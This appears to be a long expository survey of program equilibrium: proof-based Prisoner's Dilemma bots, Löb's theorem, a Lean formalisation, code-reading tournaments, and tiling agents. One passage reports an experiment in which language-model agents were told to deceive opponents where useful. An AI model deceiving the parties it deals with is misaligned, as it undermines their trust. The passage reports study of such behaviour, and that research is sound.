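### Programs that reason about implications

Critch, Dennis and Russell also describe programs that look for proofs of "if" statements. One of them, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove within its budget that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. No opponent can exploit it either, because whenever CIMCIC cooperates, the proved implication means that its opponent cooperates too. With a large enough budget, it cooperates with CooperateBot, DupocBot and copies of itself.

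DIMCID is a similar program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, for large enough k, DIMCID defects against every program. This corrects the 2022 paper, which gave the plausible example that DIMCID would cooperate with CooperateBot, a program that never defects.

Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects. An implication with a false premise is true, so a slightly longer proof establishes "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects". DIMCID finds that proof and defects. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect, and by the bounded version of Löb's theorem such a proof exists, regardless of how the opponent behaves.

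CIMCIC avoids this trap because it cooperates when its search succeeds, which makes the premise of its implication true. The implication then holds only if its conclusion about the opponent is also true. DIMCID's defection makes the premise false. The result also settles the 2022 paper's question of what happens when DupocBot meets DIMCID. Both defect if k is large enough, because DupocBot cannot prove that a program that always defects will cooperate.

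### Checking the proofs in Lean

Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a small program called the kernel can verify step by step. A. M. Berns had already formalised FairBot and related agents in Lean, but with unlimited proof searches. Duclaux and colleagues' formalisation also tracks the length of each proof. It contains about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

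The researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean code, and the project took about two months. Critch had assumed a bound on the work needed to verify a proof inside the system, and about 96,000 lines of the code prove that bound.

The kernel has checked the proofs of the bounded version of Löb's theorem, the cooperation of two DupocBots, the exchange of actions, and DupocBot's defection against CupodBot. The researchers also studied all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program with a copy of itself, and proved the outcome for 69. The outcomes of the other nine depend on an unsolved problem about how long a proof must be to show that a search fails.

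Lean verifies that the theorems follow from the definitions, but readers still have to judge whether the definitions capture the intended concepts. Everything else depends on ten of them, including the definitions of proof length and of a program playing an action. Many of the checked outcomes, including the cooperation of two DupocBots, hold only for sufficiently large k, and the formalisation does not include a calculation of how large k must be.

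## Which predictions are beyond the reach of proof?

Löb's theorem lets two FairBots prove that they will cooperate, because each acts on the proof as soon as it finds one. The theorem doesn't similarly help predict that a program's search for a proof will fail. Such predictions matter because many programs take a default action when their search fails. FairBot and DupocBot defect, and CupodBot cooperates. To predict the default action, another program has to prove that a certain proof does not exist.

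### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues think an agent should take the extra point, since many things in the world behave like CooperateBot. Their example is a person with a cold who could go out and infect friends. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, but almost certainly won't. This has the form of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus cooperates by not mutating, but nobody would cooperate in return by infecting their friends.

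An agent cannot avoid this weakness by looking only at how the opponent treats it. Barasz and colleagues prove that if such an agent acts only on what PA can prove, and PA proves that it cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot. Their PrudentBot therefore checks how the opponent treats a third program as well. It cooperates if both of these conditions hold, and otherwise defects:

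1. PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. The first condition keeps PrudentBot from being exploited, as it does for FairBot. CooperateBot fails the second condition because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets a payoff of 3.

FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA cannot prove this. FairBot defects because PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so if it also proved that DefectBot cooperates, it would be inconsistent. Conversely, an inconsistent PA would prove every sentence, and Oesterheld notes that programs like FairBot would then always cooperate. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is therefore equivalent to "PA is consistent". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove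 its own consistency if it is consistent, but PA+1 has PA's consistency as an axiom.

PA can check that PA+1 contains the required proof, so PA can prove that FairBot meets the second condition. Only the first condition remains, so each program needs a proof that the other cooperates. Löb's theorem resolves this circularity as it does for two FairBots, so PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate. PA+1 also proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so two PrudentBots cooperate. If the second condition used PA instead of PA+1, PrudentBot would defect against both FairBot and copies of itself.

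PrudentBot's second check can use a system stronger than PA+1. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, PA+3 adds that PA+2 is consistent, and so on. Using a stronger system lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs, and PrudentBot stays safe because the first check is unchanged.

But no level is high enough for every opponent. For any whole number K, there is a version of WaitFairBot that cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. Any proof that this version cooperates has to establish that PA+K is consistent, which PA+K itself cannot do. Barasz and colleagues report that no agent of PrudentBot's general type can both defect against DefectBot and cooperate with WaitFairBot for every K.

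### Certifying that a search fails

Critch and colleagues asked whether PrudentBot has a version with limited computing power. Duclaux and colleagues provide one. It cooperates if it finds two proofs of at most k symbols, one that the opponent cooperates with it and one that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

Both searches use the same proof system. A stronger system is not necessary, because a limited search covers only finitely many proofs. If the search fails, the system can prove this by checking every candidate. The outcome depends on whether such a proof, or certificate, fits into k symbols.

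A bounded proof search sometimes cannot establish that a program takes its default action. AntiBot, for example, searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. The search always fails, because finding a proof would make AntiBot cooperate and contradict the proof. AntiBot therefore defects, but any proof that it does must have more than k symbols, which is too long for a search with AntiBot's own budget. If a proof that the search fails has c symbols, and d more symbols are enough to derive from AntiBot's code that it then defects, the combined proof must also be longer than k symbols, so c + d > k.

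AntiBot's search concerns its own behaviour, but the same difficulty can arise when a program searches for something unrelated to itself. Duclaux and colleagues define CupodTrollBot(k), which searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent's code is exactly that of CupodBot(k). It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates.

Suppose CupodTrollBot plays DupocBot, both with proof budget k. DupocBot is not CupodBot, so a sound proof system has no proof that it is. CupodTrollBot's search for such a proof therefore fails, and it cooperates. A person can see this immediately by relying on the system's soundness, but DupocBot cannot simply assume soundness. It has to find a proof of at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates, and that proof must show that a search with budget k fails.

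If the certificate fits, both programs cooperate and get 2 each. If it doesn't, DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodTrollBot gets −1. Nobody knows which happens for large k.

### How long is a proof of bounded consistency?

Duclaux and colleagues connect this match to a question in logic about Con(n), the sentence "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". If a contradiction had a proof in the system slightly shorter than k symbols, a few more lines would extend it to a proof of any short sentence, including "DupocBot is CupodBot". CupodTrollBot would find that proof and defect. A certificate that CupodTrollBot's search fails therefore also shows that Con(n) is true for n slightly smaller than k.

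If DupocBot finds its proof, then the system can prove Con(n) for some n only slightly below k, using only slightly more than k symbols. The gap between n and k grows no faster than log k, and the number of extra symbols grows no faster than (log k)². So if the shortest proof of Con(n) has 2n symbols for large n, DupocBot defects. Mutual cooperation is possible only if the shortest proof has about n symbols or fewer.

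A proof of Con(n) that checks every candidate separately would be exponentially long in n. Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 whether a proof of polynomial length exists, and Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, reports that the answer is yes. An earlier survey chapter by Pudlák, *The Lengths of Proofs*, outlines the argument for theories with finitely many axioms:

1. Define truth for formulas up to a complexity of n.
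2. Prove that every axiom up to that complexity is true, and that each rule of inference leads from true formulas to true formulas.
3. Prove, for each length up to n in turn, that proofs of that length contain only true formulas.
4. Since 0 = 1 is not true, no proof of at most n symbols contains it.

The proof's total length is polynomial in n. The result also holds for PA and for Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. It does not contradict Gödel's theorem, because each n needs its own definition of truth, so the argument does not give a single proof that covers all lengths.

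Friedman also proved that, for some ε greater than 0, every proof of Con(n) has at least n^ε symbols. The proof uses a sentence δ(n) that means "this sentence has no proof of at most n symbols", much like the sentence "AntiBot defects". A consistent system cannot prove δ(n) within n symbols. If it did, it could verify that proof in some larger number of symbols, f(n), and derive a contradiction in about f(n) symbols. The system can formalize this reasoning, so it has a short proof that Con(m) implies δ(n), where m is about f(n). Since any proof of δ(n) needs more than n symbols, any proof of Con(m) needs at least nearly n.

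The exponent depends on how long it takes to verify a proof inside the system. Duclaux and colleagues proved a sixteenth-power bound for their system, and with that bound the argument gives an exponent of about 1/16. Ignoring constants, this guarantees only that a proof of Con(10³²) has at least 100 symbols, which is far too weak to show that DupocBot's certificate won't fit.

Some other systems have better bounds. If a proof may name any object already shown to exist, the lower bound rises to order n/(log n)². Certain theories with finitely many axioms have proofs of length at most proportional to n. That upper bound does not cover PA, because PA needs infinitely many axioms. It remains open whether about n symbols are enough in the system that DupocBot uses.

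The certificate may be much longer if the two programs use different proof systems. Pudlák considers it very plausible that a theory has no polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of a sufficiently stronger theory. If so, a program using the weaker theory could need an impractically long proof to show that an opponent's search in the stronger theory fails. Proving this conjecture would be extremely difficult, since it would also show that P and NP are different.

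The finite PrudentBot's play depends heavily on these lengths. Duclaux and colleagues work out how it plays for large k against 14 programs, including itself. If the certificates don't fit within the budget, it defects against all 14, as DefectBot would. If they do fit, it cooperates with DupocBot, CIMCIC, a copy of itself, and EBot, a program that simulates its opponent against several others. A larger budget for the check involving DefectBot might help, much as PA+1 helped the original PrudentBot. The polynomial upper bound implies that a certificate for DupocBot's failed search would fit within some fixed power of k.

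Duclaux and colleagues left nine pairings undecided for this reason. Each involves DupocBot or CIMCIC, the two of their twelve main programs that cooperate only after finding a proof. The match between CupodBot and CIMCIC depends on two certificates and could end in mutual cooperation, mutual defection, or CIMCIC defecting while CupodBot cooperates.

Failed proof searches also cause trouble for an agent with a fallback plan. Critch and colleagues add a third action to the Prisoner's Dilemma, encroachment, which is more tempting and more harmful than defection. A sensible agent might first search for a proof of mutual cooperation, then for a proof of mutual defection, and encroach only if both searches fail. To prove mutual defection, it would have to account for the failure of the first search. Critch and colleagues don't see how to apply the bounded version of Löb's theorem to such an agent,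 and leave its construction as an open problem.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that chooses by proof must also predict what each of its actions would lead to. Demski and Garrabrant show how these predictions can fail even in a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent knows its own source code and its universe's source code, a program that outputs 5 if the agent takes the $5 and 10 if it takes the $10.

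The agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5, the universe outputs x, and if I take the $10, it outputs y". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though the design looks safe.

Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, the universe outputs 5, and if the agent takes the $10, the universe outputs 0". The argument goes as follows:

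1. Suppose P is provable. The agent finds a proof, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the $5.
2. The universe then outputs 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the $10. An implication with a false premise is true, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. The proof system can carry out steps 1 to 3, so it proves that if P is provable, then P is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

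A sound proof system does not prevent this mistake, because every sentence the agent proves here is true. The second half of P is true only because the agent never takes the $10, so more thinking does not correct the mistake. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P spurious. DIMCID, which defects if it proves that its cooperation would imply its opponent's defection, defects against every program for the same reason.

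Replacing proofs with probabilities does not remove the difficulty. An agent that is certain it will not take the $10 assigns that action probability 0. To calculate the expected value of taking the $10, it would have to divide by that probability, so the expected value is undefined.

One proposed remedy is to change the order of the search, so that the agent looks for any proof about the results of both actions, starting with the shortest, and acts on the first one it finds. In this example it would quickly prove that taking the $5 yields 5 and taking the $10 yields 10, and take the $10. But this works only because the universe is so simple. If a more complicated program with the same behaviour replaces it, the genuine proof becomes longer while the spurious proof hardly grows, so the agent finds the spurious one first.

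Another remedy is called playing chicken with the proof system. Before comparing its options, the agent searches for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it immediately takes that action. A sound system cannot contain such a proof, because the agent would make the proved sentence false by taking the action.

This rule blocks the spurious proof. From the universe's code, the agent can prove that taking the $10 yields 10. If it could also prove P, it could prove that taking the $10 yields both 10 and 0, which is impossible, and therefore that it does not take the $10. The rule would then make it take the $10, so it would have proved something false. A sound system cannot do that, so P has no proof. With limited searches, the first search must cover somewhat longer proofs than the second to include this combined argument.

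This rule also makes the agent hard for others to predict. Suppose an agent that applies it to all proofs in PA plays against FairBot. If PA proved that the agent cooperates, PA would also prove that it does not defect, and the rule would make it defect. So PA contains no such proof, and FairBot defects. Although the rule protects the agent from spurious proofs about itself, it also prevents the kind of cooperation that FairBot achieves with its own copies.

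Demski and Garrabrant discuss a similar rule for agents that learn from experience. An agent that is too sure of its next action takes a different one. This is one way to implement epsilon-exploration, in which an agent tries each action with some small probability. If the agent plays enough similar games, it can learn what its actions lead to. But it learns only what happens when it takes an action unexpectedly, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action as a matter of policy.

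One example is an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer may not foresee a rare random theft, or may not think it worth punishing. Stealing therefore looks profitable when the applicant tries it at random, even though an applicant who stole as a policy would not get the job.

Slight uncertainty about its own hardware is also not enough for the agent. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous because it would be malfunctioning if it did. If it always goes left for this reason, it never learns whether the right path is better.

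### The cost of the search

Even when a proof fits within the budget, the agent still has to find it. Critch and colleagues assume for simplicity that their programs go through all strings of symbols in alphabetical order, so the search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. The result that two DupocBots cooperate does not depend on this order. If both programs checked the proof of that result first, they would stop within a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues suggest borrowing search methods from proof assistants, which help mathematicians write formal proofs. They conjecture that two DupocBots built this way could run and cooperate on an ordinary computer.

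No one knows how fast a general search for proofs could be, because the P versus NP problem is unsolved. If P equals NP, some method finds proofs of at most k symbols in time polynomial in k.

A faster proof search would make larger values of k practical, but it would not change the outcome of a match at a given k. DupocBot's move against CupodTrollBot depends on whether a proof of at most k symbols exists.

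## What happens when programs that read each other are set to play?

In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a tournament on the forum LessWrong in which programs played the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma after receiving each other's source code. Each entrant submitted one function in Scheme, a language that makes it easy to run another program's text. Every entry played one round against each of the others and had ten seconds to return "cooperate" or "defect". A program that ran out of time got a cooperator's payoff, and its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector, so stalling was always worse than defecting. The entrant with the highest total score won half a bitcoin.

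Mennen (2013) lists 21 entries in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*. The top three, with 39, 38 and 36 points, all ignored the opponent's code and chose at random. Margaret Sy's winning program defected about 80% of the time, and the other two half the time. Glass (2026) concludes in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that the attempts to analyse code failed thoroughly.

Luck explains part of this result. When a reader reran the tournament 100 times and averaged the scores, Sy's program fell to third place and the other two to sixth and seventh. Three entries were identical programs that always cooperated. They scored 24, 28 and 26 in the original tournament, but all averaged about 26.1 in the reruns.

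The best program in the reruns, by an entrant called Quinn, averaged 37.1 points. It cooperated with CooperateBots, but against any other program it waited nine seconds and then defected. It therefore cooperated when an opponent tested it against CooperateBot, as the sample entry in the rules did. The wait made opponents run out of time if they ran it twice against anything else.

A program by selbram came second. It was meant to copy its opponent's move, but only if the opponent could reproduce its own source code correctly. No opponent passed this check in the original tournament, so the program always defected. Another reader found that all but two of the programs that cooperated with it would also have cooperated with DefectBot. High scores therefore came mostly from exploiting weak programs. Selbram had expected far more mutual cooperation.

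### Eight programs with proved outcomes

Duclaux and colleagues avoid luck and time limits by proving what each program does instead of running it. Their main library has eight programs. It includes CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot, which defects unless it proves that its opponent cooperates, and CupodBot, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. The other four simulate the opponent against simple programs, and the last three of these come from Mennen's tournament:

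- **TitForTatBot** cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot, and otherwise defects.
- **DBot** defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot, and otherwise cooperates.
- **OBot** cooperates if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot, and otherwise defects.
- **EBot** defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent, and defects if the opponent does neither.

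The table gives the row program's payoff in each match when proof budgets are large. The payoff is 2 if both programs cooperate, 0 if both defect, 3 if only the row program defects, and −1 if only the row program cooperates. The column headings leave out "Bot".

| | Cooperate | Defect | TitForTat | D | O | E | Dupoc | Cupod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
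| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **TitForTatBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **DBot** | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1† | 2 |
| **OBot** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **EBot** | 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −1† | 2 |
| **DupocBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3† | 0 | 3† | 2 | 3 |
| **CupodBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

† These outcomes depend on the open question of how long a proof of bounded consistency must be. The table assumes that the proof DupocBot needs is too long for its budget.

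Players may also choose among the programs at random. With these payoffs, the game has 21 extreme equilibria, which are the corner points of the full set of equilibria. They form three groups:

- In 16 of them, both players always cooperate and get 2 each.
- In one, each player chooses CooperateBot with probability 1/2, OBot with probability 1/3 and EBot with probability 1/6. Both cooperate 11/18 of the time, and each averages 1.5.
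- In the other four, both players always defect and get 0. Each uses either DefectBot alone or a mixture of DefectBot and OBot.

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. No other program appears in all of these equilibria. The bound follows from the table. Only CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot appear in the fully cooperative equilibria, so let c, t and d be their probabilities:

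1. A player who switches to DefectBot gets 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against the other two. This must not exceed the cooperative payoff of 2, so 3c ≤ 2.
2. A player who switches to OBot gets 2 against CooperateBot, 3 against TitForTatBot and 0 against DupocBot, so 2c + 3t ≤ 2.
3. Since t = 1 − c − d, the second condition becomes d ≥ (1 − c)/3. The first limits c to 2/3, so d is at least 1/9.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations using replicator dynamics, a model in which programs meet at random and those with above-average payoffs become more common. They drew 1,000 starting populations at random, and all reached full cooperation. CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DupocBot survived together in 955 populations, and DupocBot survived alone in eight. DupocBot's final share was never below 15%.

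Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, but DupocBot can spread in a population of DefectBots. Either program gets 0 when it meets a DefectBot, while a DupocBot gets 2 when it meets another DupocBot. This advantage is small when DupocBots are rare.

The researchers repeated the analysis with other libraries. Removing CupodBot did not change the share of populations that reached full cooperation. Adding CupodTrollBot and a counterpart that defects only against DupocBot lowered that share to 97.5%. The counterpart cooperates with DefectBot, which gives DefectBot an advantage. Every population reached full cooperation again when the library also included CIMCIC and a related program. CIMCIC cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's.

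If DupocBot's budget is large enough for the proofs it needs, it cooperates with DBot and EBot. The three groups of equilibria remain, and two new equilibria appear, both partly cooperative. In the simulations, 959 of 1,000 populations reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still defecting at the end.

### Partial knowledge of the opponent

In a second model by Duclaux and colleagues, a program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief assigns each of the eight programs a probability of being the opponent. The program computes what it would do against each of them, and cooperates if those it would cooperate with have a combined probability of at least α, which represents its caution. Defectors can exploit DupocBot in this model because they may resemble programs that cooperate.

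The belief gives more weight to programs that are similar to the real opponent. With behavioural signals, two candidates are more similar when they treat fewer of the eight programs differently. With syntactic signals, they are more similar when fewer edits would turn one's code into the other's.

The transparency level t is the average share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. With eight equally likely programs, the initial uncertainty is 3 bits, so a signal with t = 0.48 removes 1.44 of them on average. The table shows the lowest t, in steps of 0.01, at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

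| Caution α | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At or above the threshold, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below it, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural signals. In those ranges, populations cycled among four programs, and both players cooperated about 20% of the time. At caution 1, even a tiny chance of facing DefectBot makes DupocBot defect, so cooperation requires complete knowledge.

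Information about the opponent helps only if it reveals something about how the opponent will act. Suppose each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the other player but acts differently. Duclaux and colleagues prove that players who each choose a single program then have the same equilibrium outcomes as in the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means mutual defection. For example, a player who only tests the opponent on known inputs cannot deter it from defecting on others.

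The thresholds also assume that DupocBot's proofs do not fit. If they do fit, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no single threshold. At higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear in separate ranges of low transparency.

### Language models that read code

A language model can read an opponent's code without a formal proof, but may misread it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well twelve models predict what programs do. The models read 239 Python strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers ran the strategies to get the correct answers.

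They also tested versions with the class names replaced and versions with all names scrambled. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini are reasoning models, and the other models were prompted to reason step by step.

| Model | Original names | Class names replaced | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 83.0 |
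| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83.8 | 83.8 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 83.4 | 87.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 83.0 | 80.1 | 75.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 82.2 | 78.8 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.1 | 78.4 | 72.2 |
| Mistral Small | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.1 | 75.1 | 65.6 |

Some models were much less accurate without step-by-step reasoning; Mistral Small got only 40.2% right on the original code. The models were also less accurate on strategies that use random numbers. The task is easier than predicting an opponent that itself reads code, because the other player always cooperates and running the strategy for ten rounds gives the answer.

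In a second experiment, agents based on Kimi K2 wrote programs that could read each other's code. Both agents in a pair wrote new programs ten times, and could see their opponent's previous program before each rewrite. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where useful. The agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and a player loses points when the other takes their coins.

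The programs analysed their opponent's code most in the first round and much less after that. The agents still responded to each other, but did so when rewriting their programs. GPT-4o, acting as judge, classed only 9.9% of the later programs as independent of the opponent's previous program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat.

The deceptive agents did not score much higher than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner applied replicator dynamics to the average payoffs, the agents told only to maximise payoff took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of either non-deceptive or deceptive agents was stable. The researchers call these outcomes approximate program equilibria, but compared only three sets of instructions, so a different program might do better.

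In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), o4-mini wrote the best response it could to another program's code, then revised it using error messages and scores. The two players took turns. They quickly found the best joint outcome in three games where both always receive the same payoff. In a harder task, where two agents must collect food together on a grid, results varied widely and got worse in later rounds. Since the players' interests matched in all of these tasks, neither had a reason to exploit the other.

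In *RevengeBench*, Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026) hid the opponent's code and asked models to reconstruct it from play. The 75 target programs came from five games. In each of five rounds, a model watched 20 matches and could write up to five opponents to test the target. The score measured how much closer the model's program came to the target's moves than a simple starter program did. GPT-5 closed 72% of the gap and GPT-oss-120b closed 34%. Writing test opponents helped the stronger models most. When models wrote programs to beat the target, the reconstructed code helped the weaker models most.

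Glass replaced code with plain English. In each round, one player either splits a sum equally with the other or takes all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' written strategies and works out what the player dividing the sum would do. Of the nine strategies, Mirror scored highest. It shares if and only if the other player would share with it. Eight of the nine strategies, including Mirror itself, shared with Mirror. Five shared with the strategy that always shares, and one shared with the strategy that always takes.

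When Mirror meets a copy of itself, sharing and taking are both consistent with its rule, and the model chose sharing. FairBot gets the same result from Löb's theorem, but Mirror's depends on the model's judgement. The payoffs also favour sharing, since receiving one share makes up for giving about five.

### How much depends on the library

The finding that every fully cooperative equilibrium includes DupocBot depends on which eight programs are in the library. Of these, only OBot gets more than 2 against TitForTatBot, so if OBot were removed, two TitForTatBots would form a fully cooperative equilibrium without DupocBot. The equilibrium between two DupocBots does not depend on the library, because no program can exploit DupocBot.

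The transparency thresholds are also specific to this library. Adding a ninth program would change both the beliefs and the initial uncertainty, which could move the 0.48 threshold.

A small library can show that an outcome is possible or disprove a general claim, but not how often the outcome would occur among programs people actually write. Duclaux and colleagues drew their starting populations evenly from all possible mixtures of eight working programs. Mennen's entrants submitted CooperateBots, random programs and faulty code analysers, and the program with the best average score defected against almost all of them.

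## Can an agent trust a successor whose actions it cannot foresee?

An agent can choose its successor's code, but not its opponent's. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) study an agent that acts only when it can prove that the action will achieve its goal. One possible action is to build a successor that follows the same rule. If the agent can approve such a successor, and the successor can approve another, the design repeats like a pattern of tiles, so they call this property tiling.

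They chose proofs because the risk of error adds up over many rewrites. If each rewrite had an independent 1% chance of a fatal mistake, the chance of at least one fatal mistake in 100 rewrites would be about 63%. A proof adds no such risk if the axioms are true.

### Expecting a win without knowing the moves

A chess player can expect a stronger player to win without knowing which moves will do it. *Vingean reflection* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations. This gave them good reason to believe it would try to win and would play well.

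Under Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean principle, an agent's trust in its successor must not depend on knowing the successor's particular actions in advance. They named it after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict anything smarter than themselves.

Backward induction, a standard method of planning, violates the principle. It starts from the last decision, works out the best choice in every situation that could arise, and then moves back one decision at a time. The agent therefore has to work out all of its successor's choices before it can make its own. Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, object to the usual model of expected utility maximisation on the same grounds. A proof can avoid the problem because it can cover every action the successor might take without identifying the one it will take.

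### The Löbian obstacle

Let G be the agent's goal and T its proof system, which includes Peano arithmetic (PA). The agent takes an action a only if T proves a → G, meaning "if I take a, the goal is achieved". Suppose it could build a successor with the same goal, rule and proof system, and that the successor always finds some action it can take. The agent would like to argue as follows:

1. The successor will take some action b.
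2. It takes b only if T proves b → G.
3. Whatever T proves is true, so b → G is true.
4. The successor takes b, so the goal is achieved.

The agent can establish the first two lines from the successor's code, and the fourth follows from the others. The third is the Löbian obstacle. For the agent to use it, T would have to prove □(b → G) → (b → G) for every action b open to the successor. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it proves b → G. T would therefore have to prove that every one of those actions, including doing nothing, achieves the goal, in which case the successor's judgement would not matter.

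The agent could still accept any particular proof the successor showed it. For each specific text p, T proves "if p is a proof of φ, then φ". This is because if p is a proof of φ, T proves φ, and otherwise T proves that p is not a proof of φ. But the agent has to decide whether to build the successor before it knows which proof the successor will find.

The obstacle also blocks changes that look obviously safe. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows this with an agent that has a default action and two components, a suggester and a verifier. The suggester, which is not fully trusted, proposes another action along with a proof that this action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent takes the proposed action if the verifier finds the proof valid, and otherwise takes the default.

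Anyone who thinks the proof system is sound can see that this agent does at least as well as its default. The agent cannot use the same reasoning to approve a successor that differs only in having a better suggester. By Löb's theorem, it would have to prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's default, which would mean the default is the worst action available. In this model, leaving its own code unchanged is also a choice of successor, so the agent cannot justify that this way either.

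Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself once it proves that the rewrite is an improvement, has the same difficulty and a second one. By default the machine carries on as it is, so to prove that a rewrite is strictly better, it has to rule out that carrying on would lead to the best possible result. It cannot do so, because it cannot prove that its own verifier is consistent. An inconsistent verifier would accept a proof of anything, and might happen to accept the best possible plan.

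### Passing the task on

Proofs about successors are much easier when the successors do not act on proofs themselves. Suppose a program's goal is to get a button pressed, and it starts with a number n. If n is 0, it presses the button. Otherwise it builds a copy of itself that starts with n − 1, using the recursion theorem to get its own code. PA proves by induction that the button gets pressed for every n. The program with 0 presses it, and if the program with n leads to a press, so does the program with n + 1. The proof does not assume that whatever PA proves is true.

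Without the number, each program just builds an exact copy of itself. It is still true that if the copy leads to a press, the original does too. But the induction has no base case, and no program ever presses the button.

An agent that trusts its successor's proofs can talk itself into this endless chain. Suppose it wants the button pressed but does not care when. At each step, it waits if it can prove that the button will be pressed later, and otherwise presses it. If T could prove that its own theorems are true, the agent would reason:

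1. At the next step, I will either press the button or wait.
2. If I wait, I will have proved that the button will be pressed after that, and whatever I prove is true.
3. Either way, the button will be pressed, so I can wait now.

The agent can make the same argument at every later step, so it waits forever. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. The paradox arises whenever the agent trusts its successor's reasoning enough. They report that a system using probabilities instead of proofs failed in almost the same way.

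An agent without the trust assumption cannot complete line 2. It finds no proof that waiting is safe, so it presses the button immediately. The Löbian obstacle therefore also protects the agent from the paradox, and any way around the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

### Successors with weaker systems

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ adds axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ does the same for T₁, and so on. An agent with T₇ can approve a successor with T₆, because T₇ includes axioms stating that whatever T₆ proves is true, as line 3 of the argument requires. Löb's theorem does not apply, since no system in the chain has axioms stating that whatever it proves is true.

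This also ensures that the button gets pressed. The agent with T₇ may wait, and so may the next six, but the agent with T₀ cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button.

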